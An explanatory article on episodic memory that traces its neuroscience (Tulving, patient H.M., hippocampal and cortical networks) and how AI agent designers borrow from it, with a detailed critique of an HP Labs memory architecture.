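# Brain-inspired episodic memory for AI agents: what has been borrowed from the hippocampus and the medial temporal lobe

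## What is episodic memory, and what do AI agents have in its place?

Episodic memory is memory of particular past events, including what happened, where and when. Psychologists distinguish it from semantic memory, which is general knowledge not tied to the occasion when a person learned it, and from working memory, which is the small amount of information a person keeps available for current use. In humans, memory for events depends on the medial temporal lobe (MTL), the inner part of the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the term, and some ideas about how this region works, for their agents, which are programs that observe a situation and act in it over many steps.

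A visit to the cinema uses episodic, semantic and working memory. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, illustrates episodic memory with a person's recollection of driving to a new cinema the week before and of someone in the audience being noisy. Semantic memory includes knowing where the cinema is or what sort of person the leading actor is, and this knowledge remains usable after the memory of the evening has faded. Repeating "row F, seat 12" on the way down the aisle uses working memory, and few people could recall the seat number a week later.

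### Remembering an event and knowing about it

The contrast between episodic and semantic memory goes back to a 1972 essay by the psychologist Endel Tulving. He first used it to distinguish two kinds of information, personal events and general facts, but later found this inadequate. In the usual laboratory experiment, people studied a list of words and then recalled or recognised them, so they were tested on "what" and hardly ever on "where" or "when". A correct answer also didn't show how the person had reached it. Tulving (2002) explained in *Episodic Memory* that one person may recollect the moment when a word appeared on the list, which he counts as remembering, while another simply knows that it was there, which he does not.

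Tulving called this "mental time travel". The person relives the event, aware that it happened to them and that it is over. According to *The history of episodic memory*, the phrase began as a "device" to help readers of Tulving's 1983 book distinguish episodic memory from other kinds, and only later became central to the theory. By 2002 Tulving saw the essence of episodic memory as the combination of a self, a sense of subjective time, and autonoetic (self-knowing) awareness. He thought this combination was probably unique to humans.

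Tulving's best evidence came from K.C., a Toronto man who had a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at 30. K.C. could still play chess and the organ. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map, knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic, and knew that he had spent a lot of time there. But he could not remember a single event, at the cottage or anywhere else, from more than a minute or two earlier, and he could not say what he was going to do later that day. It seems, then, that a person can know many facts about his own past without remembering the events themselves. However, K.C.'s injuries covered many brain regions, so we cannot tell from his case which damage caused his memory loss. Some psychologists still prefer to think of memory as one system with several uses.

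The simpler criterion of what, where and when has survived alongside the richer one of re-experiencing an event, largely because experimenters can test it. *Perspectives on Episodic-Like and Episodic Memory* recounts how the simpler criterion led to experiments on animals, and researchers credit scrub jays, which hide food and return for it, with "episodic-like" memory. It also suits machines because an engineer can check whether a system returns the right event with the right place and date, but has no comparable check for whether the system re-experiences anything.

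### The medial temporal lobe and patient H.M.

The MTL consists of the hippocampus, a curled structure deep inside the lobe, and the entorhinal, perirhinal and parahippocampal cortices next to it. Its link with memory became clear after September 1953, when the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, H.M., to try to control his epilepsy. The seizures became less incapacitating, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

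*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the psychologist Brenda Milner's examination of H.M. in April 1955. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a standard memory scale. He gave the date as March 1953. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not remember having eaten at all. His mother said that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better at them.

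H.M.'s amnesia lasted until he died in 2008, but it spared his short-term memory and his ability to learn a motor skill. According to *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009), he could carry on a conversation and repeat back six or seven digits, as healthy people can. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it, then forgot the whole episode when his attention moved elsewhere. He also learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he had no memory of having done the task.

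H.M.'s memory loss cannot be attributed to the hippocampus alone, because the surgeon also removed the amygdala and neighbouring cortex, and patients with damage only to the hippocampus have a milder impairment. The other patients in the 1957 report give some further evidence. A woman who had lost only the tissue in front of the hippocampus had an excellent memory, whereas every patient whose surgery damaged the hippocampus and the adjoining gyrus on both sides had some deficit. H.M.'s case also doesn't show that memory for events is separate from memory for facts, since he had great trouble learning both new events and new facts. Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, finds consistent evidence that amnesia impairs memory for events but mixed evidence that it impairs memory for facts, since some people who acquired amnesia at birth or in infancy have still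 built up general knowledge. Allen also reports a continuing dispute over whether working memory for relations between things survives this kind of brain damage.

In a test of famous faces from before his operation, H.M. did as well as or better than people of his age, which suggests that the MTL is not where old knowledge is permanently stored. But in his seventies he could not recount a single event from a specific time and place. Some researchers concluded that memories of events need the MTL for as long as they last. Squire is cautious about this conclusion, because by then brain scans showed new damage elsewhere, and other patients with very severe amnesia could recollect remote events in full.

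### Where an AI system can keep information

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. These agents have three places to keep information, which differ greatly in what they can hold about the past.

The first is the network's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. They store what the model learned in a blended form, usually with no trace of the occasion on which it was learned, so they most resemble semantic memory. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Changing them later takes a lot of computation and can damage what the network had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

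The context window is the text that a model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools it has used. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, equates working memory with the contents of this window. The comparison is fair in that both are temporary, since a model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, but it is loose on size. Leading models of late 2025 accepted roughly a million tokens (pieces of words), while a person can hold only a handful of items in working memory, although Liang and colleagues note that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long window.

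Anything that must outlast the session goes into an external memory, a store outside the network that the system can write to and read from. The store may be far larger than the context window, so the system has to search it, commonly by embedding. A network converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts each incoming question the same way, finds the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and copies them into the context window, where the model reads them along with the question. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the store contained the note "Tuesday: new cinema, man shouting through the film", the system could find it with the query "Which evening was the noisy one?", although the two have almost no words in common.

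Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, liken a model's weights to the neocortex (the brain's outer sheet, where lasting knowledge is thought to be stored) and RAG to the hippocampus. The comparison is reasonable in that it pairs a fast, searchable store with a slow one. But many RAG systems search an encyclopedia or a company's documents, which hold general knowledge by Tulving's distinction, however quickly the system fetches it. Liang and colleagues make a more useful distinction between traditional RAG, which connects a model to a fixed body of text, and an agent's memory, which keeps taking in what the agent does and what happens as a result.

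### One term, several meanings

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, an "episode" is simply one run of a task from start to finish, and "episodic memory" often means a store that carries something from one run to another. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, built a good example at DeepMind. Their agent used an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running list of numbers, the cell state, and updates it at every step. Ordinarily the agent cleared this state after each task and had to explore from scratch when the same task came round again. The researchers instead saved the final state together with a description of the context. When a similar context reappeared, the agent looked up the nearest match and added the saved state to its current one:

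$$c_t = i_t \circ c_{in} + f_t \circ c_{t-1} + r_t \circ c_{ep}$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the new input, $c_{t-1}$ is the previous state and $c_{ep}$ is the state from the store. The network learns to open or close the gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $r_t$ for each element.

In the simplest test, the agent chose among ten levers, one of which gave a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, and a ten-digit barcode identified the arrangement. The agent with the store collected far more reward than the same agent without it. In a harder version, with handwritten characters in place of barcodes, its losses shrank each time a character came back, even though the researchers had frozen its weights. The store worked, but it returned the outcome of earlier exploration, in a form suited to this particular network. Neural Episodic Control, another design from the same field, keeps even less of the event. It pairs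 a compressed description of each situation with an estimate of the reward that an action will bring, as *Successor Feature Neural Episodic Control* (2021) explains.

*A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* (Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues, 2020), a short paper from HP Labs, points out that the saved state differs from episodic memory in psychology because nobody can decode it to recover what the agent went through. Researchers can fairly easily see what such a system writes and reads at each step, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) notes, and can compare it with recordings from brains. But they see only lists of numbers, from which they can't reconstruct the agent's experience.

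For language-model agents, episodic memory usually means a dated text record. *MemMachine* (2026) treats every turn of a conversation as an episode and stores it with the time, the participants and the session. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical system that embeds a summary of each past episode and retrieves the most similar ones when it gets a new task. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps two readable text files, one episodic and one semantic, and uses no embeddings. After each reset, it sees the full semantic file but only a one-line summary of each episodic entry.

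Even within this field, usage varies. Liang and colleagues define an agent's episodic memory as its log of tasks, tools and solution paths, which they say conveys "how to do things". Psychologists would call that procedural knowledge, the kind that H.M. kept when he learned mirror drawing. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* stays closer to Tulving's usage. In its example, a customer-service agent keeps each request to return a product as an episodic record. After hundreds of them, it may extract a semantic rule, for instance that customers who "received damaged items within 7 days" qualify for express replacement. On that account, the hard question is when a record should turn into a rule. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) raises the more basic question of where an episode begins and ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists practical problems with logs, which grow with every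 interaction, gather noise and can leak private remarks.

A log like this passes the test of recording what happened and when, and often where, but it does less well by Tulving's later standard. An agent reading its own log is in something like K.C.'s position with the cottage. It has facts about its past but nothing else to go back to, so it can't recover anything the writer of the note left out.

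### Reasons for wanting more

Murphy and colleagues want an agent to be able to relive its experience, communicate about it and learn from it. By reliving, they mean that the agent can restore its earlier picture of its surroundings and move through it forwards or backwards in time. Their design, derived from the MTL, rebuilds that picture from a compact record. In their example, a person asks the agent to "Show me where you were", and a suitable answer might be an image. A text log cannot supply that unless it describes the place in detail.

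Communication covers passing on lessons, explaining why the agent acted as it did on a given occasion, and talking with people more naturally. Text records serve these purposes fairly well because people can read them. Their value as explanations depends on who can change them. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) recommends that agents not be able to edit their memories, whereas the agent in *Is this machine playing?* writes and maintains its own files. *MemMachine* keeps the raw conversation as the reference copy, partly so that people can audit it.

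Learning is the weakest of the HP Labs reasons on its own, because the agent that Ritter and colleagues built learned well from its past without a decodable record. Over a longer period, such a record is more useful, because engineers can train a new network on it or return to it with a question nobody had thought of at the time, whereas a saved LSTM state is of little use outside the network that produced it.

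## How do the hippocampus and the cortex divide the work of remembering an event?

A full memory of the noisy evening at the cinema includes a man, a film, a particular auditorium, and the fact that the man sat a few rows behind and started shouting halfway through. Neuroscientists long treated the hippocampus and the cortex beside it as a single memory system. In *What does the functional organization of cortico-hippocampal networks tell us*, Reagh and Ranganath (2018) describe a near-consensus that the hippocampus does a different job from its neighbours. On the usual account, the cortex represents the people, the things and the setting, and the hippocampus links those that belonged to one occasion.

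### Two networks in the cortex

Ranganath and Ritchey (2012), in *Two cortical systems for memory-guided behaviour*, based their version of this account on how brain regions are connected. The perirhinal and parahippocampal cortices both connect with the hippocampus, but their connections with the rest of the brain differ. Ranganath and Ritchey place the perirhinal cortex in an anterior temporal (AT) network and the parahippocampal cortex in a posterior medial (PM) network.

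| | AT network | PM network |
|---|---|---|
| Region beside the hippocampus | Perirhinal cortex | Parahippocampal cortex |
| Main partners | Underside of the temporal pole, lateral orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala | Retrosplenial and posterior cingulate cortices, precuneus, angular gyrus, medial prefrontal cortex |
| Route into the hippocampus | Lateral entorhinal cortex | Medial entorhinal cortex |
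| What it represents | People and things, what they are like and whether they matter | Place, time, and how people, things and actions relate |
| At the cinema | The man, his voice, the nuisance he was | The auditorium, his seat behind, the shouting that began mid-film |

The PM network therefore handles the arrangement of the scene. Ranganath and Ritchey suggest that it builds a "situation model", a mental sketch of where everyone is, the order of events, and why they happened. In their example, someone meets a friend in the street and the two walk to a coffee shop. The AT network connects the friend's face with the name Maria and the knowledge that she is a friend. The PM network uses the theatre next to the coffee shop to establish the location, and keeps track of the order of events and the reason for the walk.

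Some of the clearest evidence for the split comes from brain damage. Rats with lesions in the postrhinal cortex, the rat equivalent of the parahippocampal cortex, still noticed a new object or a new pairing of familiar objects, but not a familiar object in the wrong box. Perirhinal lesions had the opposite effect. One human patient lost most of the left perirhinal cortex and some surrounding tissue, but kept the hippocampus and parahippocampal cortex. The patient was very poor at sensing whether an item was familiar, but recollected the context of particular items normally.

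Two kinds of dementia fit the same pattern. Semantic dementia mostly damages AT regions, and patients lose their knowledge of things, so they may mistake a zebra for a horse. Alzheimer's disease does more harm to PM regions and to memory for events. This evidence is imperfect, though, because both diseases also damage the hippocampus.

### Into the hippocampus and back out

The lateral and medial parts of the entorhinal cortex, which carry the two networks' signals to the hippocampus, are best understood in rats. Ranganath and Ritchey say it is unclear whether the separation is as strong in primates. But brain scans in people show that the perirhinal cortex is more closely linked to the front of the hippocampus and the parahippocampal cortex to the back.

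Inside the hippocampus, the signals about the man and the auditorium come together in the dentate gyrus and CA3, where, on this account, the hippocampus stores a trace that links them. The dentate gyrus gives similar events dissimilar patterns (pattern separation), so that two visits to the same cinema aren't confused with each other. A more direct pathway runs from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 and the subiculum, other parts of the hippocampus, and keeps the two kinds of information largely separate. Ranganath and Ritchey speculate that this pathway refines what each network represents, for instance by making the man's face more distinct.

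Recall runs the other way. Suppose the man turns up in a bus queue a week later. Reagh and Ranganath would expect the sight of him to activate his representation in the perirhinal cortex, which passes a signal to the hippocampus. Through pattern completion, the hippocampus recovers the whole stored pattern from this partial cue. It then reactivates the auditorium in the parahippocampal cortex, and other things from that evening, such as the film, in the perirhinal cortex. From there the wider AT and PM networks fill in what sort of man he was and how the evening went. Researchers call this return of an earlier cortical pattern "reinstatement".

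The same account explains why we can recognize a face without remembering how we know it. A strong perirhinal representation is enough to make the man seem familiar, but recollecting the evening also requires the hippocampus and the PM network. Reagh and Ranganath caution that this division is not absolute, since settings can feel familiar too. They also note that the evidence for pattern separation in the hippocampus is indirect and the evidence for pattern completion is even weaker.

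### The hippocampus as an index

In 1986 Teyler and DiScenna proposed that the hippocampus works as an index. According to *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory* (2021), their theory holds that the hippocampus stores only the locations of the cortical modules that were active together during an event, and none of its content. The trace that links the man to the auditorium therefore needn't contain a picture of either. During the event, connections strengthen between the neurons that represent its parts and the neurons that form the index. When some of the parts occur again, they reactivate the index, which reactivates the rest. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024) combines this theory with the two networks, so that the index points to building blocks in the AT and PM regions.

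The most direct tests use engram neurons, the cells that were active when an animal learned something, which experimenters can label and later switch on or off. *Engram neurons* (2023) reports that silencing these cells in the hippocampus impairs recall and prevents the matching cells in the cortex from reactivating normally. Switching them on in the dentate gyrus promotes reactivation in the cortex. So activity in the hippocampus can bring back a cortical pattern, as the theory requires. But these experiments can't establish that the hippocampal cells store none of the event's content, because a small, compressed copy of the event could have the same effect.

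Later work has revised the theory mainly on whether the index itself holds any content. A rival theory, based on "place cells" that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, treats the hippocampus as a map of the space around the animal. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, tried to reconcile the two theories. They found that cells in CA1 that produce c-Fos, a common marker of recent activity, reliably reflect which context the animal is in. *An Integrated Index* (2020) also treats engrams as indices and considers how they might relate to place cells.

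A signal that differs between contexts is compatible with a pure index, since different events should have different entries. An orderly code, in which nearby places or moments get similar patterns, would be stronger evidence against a pure index. Reagh and Ranganath lean towards a similar view, in which the hippocampus represents how items relate to one another in space and time.

Recordings from the hippocampus of chickadees, which hoard food, support the original idea. Researchers found "barcode"-like activity as the birds formed a memory, which looks like what an index would produce. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (2026) uses a simulated network to explore how this activity, which is distinct from the contents of the memory, could help bind those contents together.

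It is also unclear how long an index lasts. Teyler and DiScenna's theory suggested that old memories might no longer need an index after the connections within the cortex had strengthened. *Competitive Trace Theory* (2013) describes an experiment in which briefly silencing CA1 cells blocked the recall of memories several weeks old, while silencing them for longer did not. The hippocampus apparently still took part in recalling these memories, but other regions could take over if CA1 stayed silenced.

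### What the two networks bring back

If the AT network represents content and the PM network represents context, each should reinstate its own kind of information when someone remembers an event. Kragel, Ezzyat and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct cortical systems reinstate the content and context of episodic memories*, tested this in 69 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients studied lists of 12 words, four from each of three categories such as zoo animals. After 20 seconds of arithmetic, they had 30 seconds to say as many of the words as they could, in any order, and recalled 31% on average.

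While the patients studied each list, the researchers fitted models to the electrical activity in each network. One model related the activity to a word's category, which stood for content, and another to its position in the list, which stood for context. They then applied the models to the period from 900 to 100 milliseconds before a patient said a remembered word. The models could decode position only from the PM network, about half a second before the patient spoke. They could decode category from both networks throughout the period, but better from the AT network. Patients with stronger reinstatement of position in the PM network tended to recall neighbouring words one after another, although the correlation was modest (0.26).

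This supports a difference of emphasis between the networks more than a strict division. During study, the two networks carried each kind of information almost equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, decoding of position scored 0.71 in the PM network and 0.70 in the AT network, and decoding of category scored 0.54 in both. Position in a word list is also a very limited kind of context, since it doesn't include a place or situation. And the study recorded activity without interfering with it, so it can't show that recall depends on these patterns.

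*Context-dependent abstraction of temporal relationships during naturalistic episodic memory* (September 2026) partly fills both gaps. People played a video game and later recalled events from it while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity patterns in the posterior medial cortex were alike when people recalled pairs of events separated by similar lengths of time, especially if the events came from the same chapter of the game. Magnetic stimulation of part of this region weakened this effect. Since the overall level of activity still tracked the time between events, the researchers concluded that the region contributes to memory for time but probably isn't solely responsible for it.

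Cooper and Ritchey (2019), in *Cortico-hippocampal network connections support the multidimensional quality of episodic memory*, used richer events to study how the networks cooperate. Twenty-eight people studied a series of objects, each in a particular colour, at a particular spot in a 360-degree panorama, and with either a neutral or an unpleasant sound. During a later scan, they first tried to remember everything about each object, then recreated its colour on a continuous scale and put it back in its place in the panorama, so the researchers could measure how far off they were.

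People got the type of sound right 76% of the time (guessing would give 50%), the colour 67% and the place 64%. Someone who remembered one feature of an object was more likely to remember the others. But how precisely they remembered the colour was unrelated to how precisely they remembered the place. Cooper and Ritchey infer that the gist of an event is stored as a unit, while the fine detail of each feature depends on something partly separate, perhaps the cortex.

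The scans showed the AT and PM networks working fairly separately while people studied the objects. During recall the networks worked more closely together, and the connections between them strengthened more than those within them. Both networks had stronger connections with the hippocampus when people remembered an object more fully and precisely. This fits the idea that the hippocampus helps to combine the information the networks supply.

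Cooper and Ritchey had also expected precise memory for colour to be associated with stronger connections within the AT network, and precise memory for place with stronger connections within the PM network. The prediction for place held, although connections with the hippocampus did not increase as expected. Precise memory for colour was instead associated with stronger connections among the AT network, the PM network and the hippocampus, and these network-level effects did not survive correction for multiple tests. Unpleasant sounds also seemed to strengthen some connections, but that evidence was weak too. The two networks evidently don't process objects and places entirely separately.

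### Two streams or more?

A bigger challenge to the account came from *Intrinsic connectivity reveals functionally distinct cortico-hippocampal networks in the human brain* (Barnett, Reilly and colleagues, 2021), which Ranganath co-wrote. The researchers scanned 40 people at rest for 25 minutes and used an algorithm to group regions of the cortex by how closely their activity rose and fell together. The perirhinal and parahippocampal cortex fell into the same group, along with parts of the parietal lobe, and the researchers called it the medial temporal network. If the 2012 account were exactly right, the two regions would have been in different groups. When they repeated the analysis on scans of 69 other people, 93% of regions were assigned to the same group as before.

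The AT and PM regions further from the hippocampus did separate, but as parts of the default mode network, a large set of regions that are active together when people are at rest. The algorithm divided this network into anterior temporal, posterior medial and medial prefrontal parts. Barnett and colleagues also calculated the effect of deleting each network from their map of the brain's connections. Deleting the medial temporal network lengthened the paths from the visual areas to the hippocampus and to the default mode network more than deleting any other network did.

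In their interpretation, the main boundary lies elsewhere. The medial temporal network may supply the perceived content of an event, including the man and the auditorium, while the default mode network would supply general knowledge about such events, such as what normally happens at a cinema. Later data-driven maps may move the boundary again, since the groups depend partly on how finely researchers set the algorithm to divide the cortex.

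The perirhinal and parahippocampal cortices may still do different things. The algorithm gives each region only one label, and Barnett and colleagues expect that a task comparing objects with scenes could separate the two. Their study did not test the routes through the entorhinal cortex, because the scans were too coarse to distinguish its lateral and medial parts. It found that the AT regions were linked more strongly to the front of the hippocampus than to the back, as predicted, but the PM regions were not linked more strongly to the back.

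Rolls, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe other cortical routes in *Selective Brain Activations and Connectivities Related to the Storage and Recall*. They scanned people as they memorised where a person or car stood in a landscape, which of two spots carried a larger reward, or which words went together. Remembering locations in a scene used a visual pathway through the medial parahippocampal cortex. Rewards also engaged the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortices, and word pairs engaged language areas in the left hemisphere.

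Information about objects reached the hippocampus through area TF, in the lateral parahippocampal cortex. Ranganath and Ritchey had counted TF as part of the parahippocampal cortex, on the context side, so at least some information about objects seems to pass through a region they assign to places. *Mental Scene and Memory Construction and the Hippocampus* (2026) shows similar connections between TF and regions that represent what things are, in scans of 171 people, but it reuses connection data from Rolls's group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

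Rolls and colleagues point out that place cells in rats respond to where the animal is, whereas many of the corresponding cells in people and other primates respond to the place being looked at. Much of the case for separate routes rests on results from rats, which may therefore not carry over in detail to primates.

The brain's physical wiring provides evidence that the PM network is important for memory. Matyi and Spielberg (2022), in *The structural brain network topology of episodic memory*, estimated the connections between brain regions in 1,041 healthy adults and compared them with scores on two memory tests. In one, people picked out words they had seen before, and in the other they put a series of pictures back in order. The associations between connection strength and memory scores mapped onto the PM system. This finding concerns differences between people and does not show what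 passes along those connections when someone remembers.

### What a designer can take from this

A designer of artificial memory can reasonably use one code for the things in a scene, another for the setting and the arrangement, and a small record for each occasion that links them. Lesion, electrode and scanning studies all give some support to separate codes, and most of the dispute is about how many there are and where their boundaries lie. The experiments with engram neurons support a linking record that can bring back activity stored elsewhere. Cooper and Ritchey's results suggest that a designer should separately measure whether the system retrieves the right combination of features and how accurately it reproduces each one.

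Kragel and colleagues could decode a word's category from both networks, so the evidence does not justify building exactly two modules and barring each from the other's information. The evidence also does not settle whether the linking record should contain anything of its own. A bare pointer takes up little space, but if training later changes the code it points to, the agent will retrieve the new version of the man or the auditorium instead of the one it stored. A record with some content would offer protection against that but take up more space. Neuroscientists haven't established which of these the hippocampus uses, or whether it keeps its entry for an event indefinitely.

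## What memory architecture did HP Labs derive from the medial temporal lobe?

Murphy and colleagues' 2020 design gives an agent one network for objects, another for the relations among them, and a store that links whatever was present at the same time. These parts follow the usual account of the anterior temporal (AT) network, the posterior medial (PM) network and the hippocampus. The store uses standard data structures, namely search trees, a hash table and a time-ordered list.

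The design rests on three properties. Recall is generative, meaning that the system rebuilds the original representations from a compact record. Recall also works from a partial cue, so one object or relation brings back everything that was present with it. Finally, an animal maintains a belief about its current surroundings, which here means an estimate of which objects are present and how they are related. Murphy and colleagues took the first two properties from research on the MTL, but for the third they cite a study of the orbitofrontal cortex, which is in the frontal lobe, so the design is only partly derived from the MTL.

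### From camera image to belief

A sense block turns an image into feature vectors, lists of numbers that describe what the image contains. Murphy and colleagues assume vision for simplicity but expect the design to work for other senses too.

The object block contains a network that converts these features into one vector for each object. The vector should be invariant, so that a mug gets the same one whether the camera sees it from the left or the right. The block then puts the vector into a working memory, where it decays unless seeing the object again refreshes it. The mug stays in working memory if someone blocks the view for two seconds, but drops out if the agent does not see it for a long time. A scene block does the same for relations, such as "mug on table".

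Together, the two working memories hold the agent's belief state, and the episodic store records how this state changes. An executive block chooses the agent's actions using the output of the object and scene blocks and anything it looks up in the store.

During recall, the store puts an earlier belief state back into working memory, and the networks regenerate the sense block's features from it. The agent can then move through the stored changes in either direction. To learn from the event, the agent may need only the belief state. The networks need to rebuild a full image only when a person asks to see the place.

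### Why the store keeps only changes

Murphy and colleagues expect the belief state to change much more slowly than the raw features, because an object's vector stays the same when the object turns or the agent moves, and working memory covers short gaps when something is out of sight. Recording only the changes should therefore take much less space than recording the camera's output.

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A robot spends ten minutes in an office kitchen with a camera running at 30 frames a second, which produces 18,000 frames. In that time, 40 objects or relations enter or leave its working memory. The store receives 40 entries, or one for every 450 frames. Eight of them might be:

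| Time | Change to working memory |
|---|---|
| 0:04 | Red mug enters |
| 0:04 | Table enters |
| 0:04 | "Red mug on table" enters |
| 3:20 | Blue mug enters |
| 3:20 | "Blue mug on shelf" enters |
| 6:10 | "Red mug on table" leaves |
| 6:10 | "Red mug in sink" enters |
| 8:45 | Blue mug leaves |

The last entry doesn't show whether the blue mug left the kitchen or the robot faced the other way until the mug's vector decayed. It records when the robot stopped counting the mug as present, which may not be when anyone moved it. A slower decay would produce fewer false departures but would keep objects in the belief state longer after they had gone. Murphy and colleagues don't suggest a decay time.

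### How the store works

Murphy and colleagues require the store to record an event accurately after a single exposure, retrieve it from a partial cue, and hold a large amount of experience. Many earlier networks with an external memory compare a query with every entry, which takes longer as the memory grows. The HP Labs store uses an index intended to avoid this slowdown.

1. For each distinct object or relation, the store keeps a record with a copy of its invariant vector and a list of the times when it entered or left working memory.
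2. Within each class of object or relation, the store builds one ordered search tree for each dimension of the vector. Each leaf of a tree stands for one value of that dimension and has its own ID.
3. When something enters or leaves working memory, the system looks up each number of its vector in the matching tree.
4. If it finds a match, it combines the IDs of the leaves into a hash, a short key computed from them. The key leads to the record, and the system adds the new time.
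5. If it finds no match, it adds new leaves to the trees and a new record to the hash table.
6. It also adds each change to a single running list in order of time.

Steps 4 and 5 need a small correction. If the store has records of a large red mug and a small blue one, a small red mug will match a leaf in every tree, even though the robot has never seen it. Only the missing record in the hash table shows that the mug is new, so the system has to check the table before it treats an object as familiar.

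The records in this store keep a copy of each vector, and the running list does the linking. Teyler and DiScenna, by contrast, proposed that the hippocampus is purely an index.

### Two queries

Suppose someone shows the robot the red mug and asks what was around when it first appeared. The networks convert the mug into a vector, the trees supply a leaf for each dimension, and the system hashes the leaves to find the record. The earliest time in the record is 0:04, so the system goes to that point in the running list and rebuilds the belief state, which contains the table and the relation "red mug on table".

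Finding the mug's latest position is harder. When someone moved the mug to the sink at 6:10, the mug neither entered nor left working memory, so its record has no entry for that time. The system has to find the relations that involve the mug, and Murphy and colleagues don't explain how a relation's vector identifies the objects it connects.

Now suppose the person wants a mug but doesn't remember its colour. In this example, a mug's vector has only three dimensions, for size, colour and handle shape, and the two mugs differ only in colour. The system searches the size and handle trees and ignores the colour tree, so both mugs match. To find "something reddish", it would search only part of the colour tree, which works because the trees are ordered and nearby values stand for similar properties.

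If a query doesn't specify a colour, the system can't compute the hash, which needs a leaf from every tree. It could try every colour leaf in turn, which is easy with two colours. But if a query left out three dimensions with 12 values each, the system would have to try 1,728 combinations. It would be better for each leaf to keep a list of the records that contain it, so that the system could find the records that appear in both the size and handle lists. Murphy and colleagues don't say which method they intend.

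### A partial prototype without measurements

Murphy and colleagues built only part of this design. They had working versions of the sense block, the network that produces invariant vectors, and the episodic store, but they don't describe a working scene block or executive. They write that the prototype could store and retrieve memories and that early results were promising. They report no measurements, such as accuracy, speed or storage, and don't compare the prototype with another memory.

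The HP Labs group planned further experiments but does not appear to have published any. *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (2023), a review, lists almost the same three requirements for a memory system, which suggests that the requirements lasted longer than the prototype. We can still judge the design by working through what it would have to do and looking at similar systems.

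### Noise, many dimensions and a long list

The most immediate problem is matching. A network rarely gives exactly the same numbers for two views of one mug, so the mug's size might come out as 0.30 in one frame and 0.31 in another. If each leaf holds an exact value, the second view leads to a different leaf and a different hash, and the store creates a duplicate record. The same mismatch can prevent a new view from refreshing the mug's entry in working memory.

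Rounding the numbers helps but does not fully solve this, because a value close to a rounding boundary can fall on either side, and a mismatch in even one dimension changes the hash. If each dimension independently had a 2% chance of landing on the wrong side, all of them would match about 82% of the time with ten dimensions, but only about 52% of the time with 32.

Searching for similar values instead of exact ones raises a different problem, because indexes lose their advantage as the number of dimensions grows. In *A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Weber, Schek and Blott (1998) found that indexes that divide the space of possible vectors into regions were slower on average than a simple scan of the whole data set once there were more than about ten dimensions. They also calculated that in 100 dimensions, a search covering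 95% of the range of every dimension would find only 0.59% of the points. For such a search, each of the 100 trees in the HP Labs store would return about 95% of the records, and comparing all these lists to find the few records they share would take more work than the full scan the trees were meant to avoid.

Weber and colleagues assumed evenly spread data with independent dimensions, which are harder to search than most real data. The HP Labs design is closer to this difficult case because it aims for dimensions that each describe a separate property. The trees therefore suit a short vector of perhaps ten properties much better than a long one.

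Li and Malik (2015), in *Fast k-Nearest Neighbour Search via Dynamic Continuous Indexing*, also used a set of ordered trees, but in a way that tolerates noise. Each tree orders the stored points along a random direction through the space. A search starts at the query's position in each tree and moves outwards, counting how often it reaches each point. A point becomes a candidate once the search has reached it in every tree in a group, and the system calculates the true distances only to the candidates. A single tree can order points wrongly. If one point is twice as far from the query as another, their bound allows up to a one-in-three chance that the farther point looks closer along a random direction. Requiring many trees to agree makes such errors unlikely.

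Li and Malik's index can't ignore colour, because each random direction mixes colour with size and every other property. The HP Labs store could borrow their method of counting candidates and checking distances while keeping one tree for each property. It would then tolerate noise and still allow queries that leave out a property. Most designers of language-model agents instead use a vector store of episode summaries, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as typical. It handles vague queries through overall similarity and has no separate dimension for colour.

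The running list is less of a problem. The simplest way to restore the belief state at a given moment is to start from the beginning and apply every change up to that moment. If the kitchen robot worked eight hours a day at the same rate, it would collect about 700,000 changes in a year. A computer could still replay these, but the work would keep growing, and Murphy and colleagues wanted to keep it bounded. An easy solution is to save a complete copy of the belief state after every thousand changes and replay only from the nearest copy. This would also limit the damage from missing an object's departure, which would otherwise leave the object in every later state.

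Soar, an agent architecture developed at the University of Michigan, shows that storing changes can work on a large scale. It had an episodic memory of this kind well before the HP Labs proposal, which does not mention Soar. Soar represents the agent's state as a graph and stores only the changes to it, with the intervals during which each part was present (Derbinsky, Li and Laird, 2012, *Algorithms for Scaling in a General Episodic Memory*). Given a partial description, it finds the most recent of the episodes that share the most features with the description, and rebuilds that episode. The Soar manual also describes commands for stepping to the next or previous episode.

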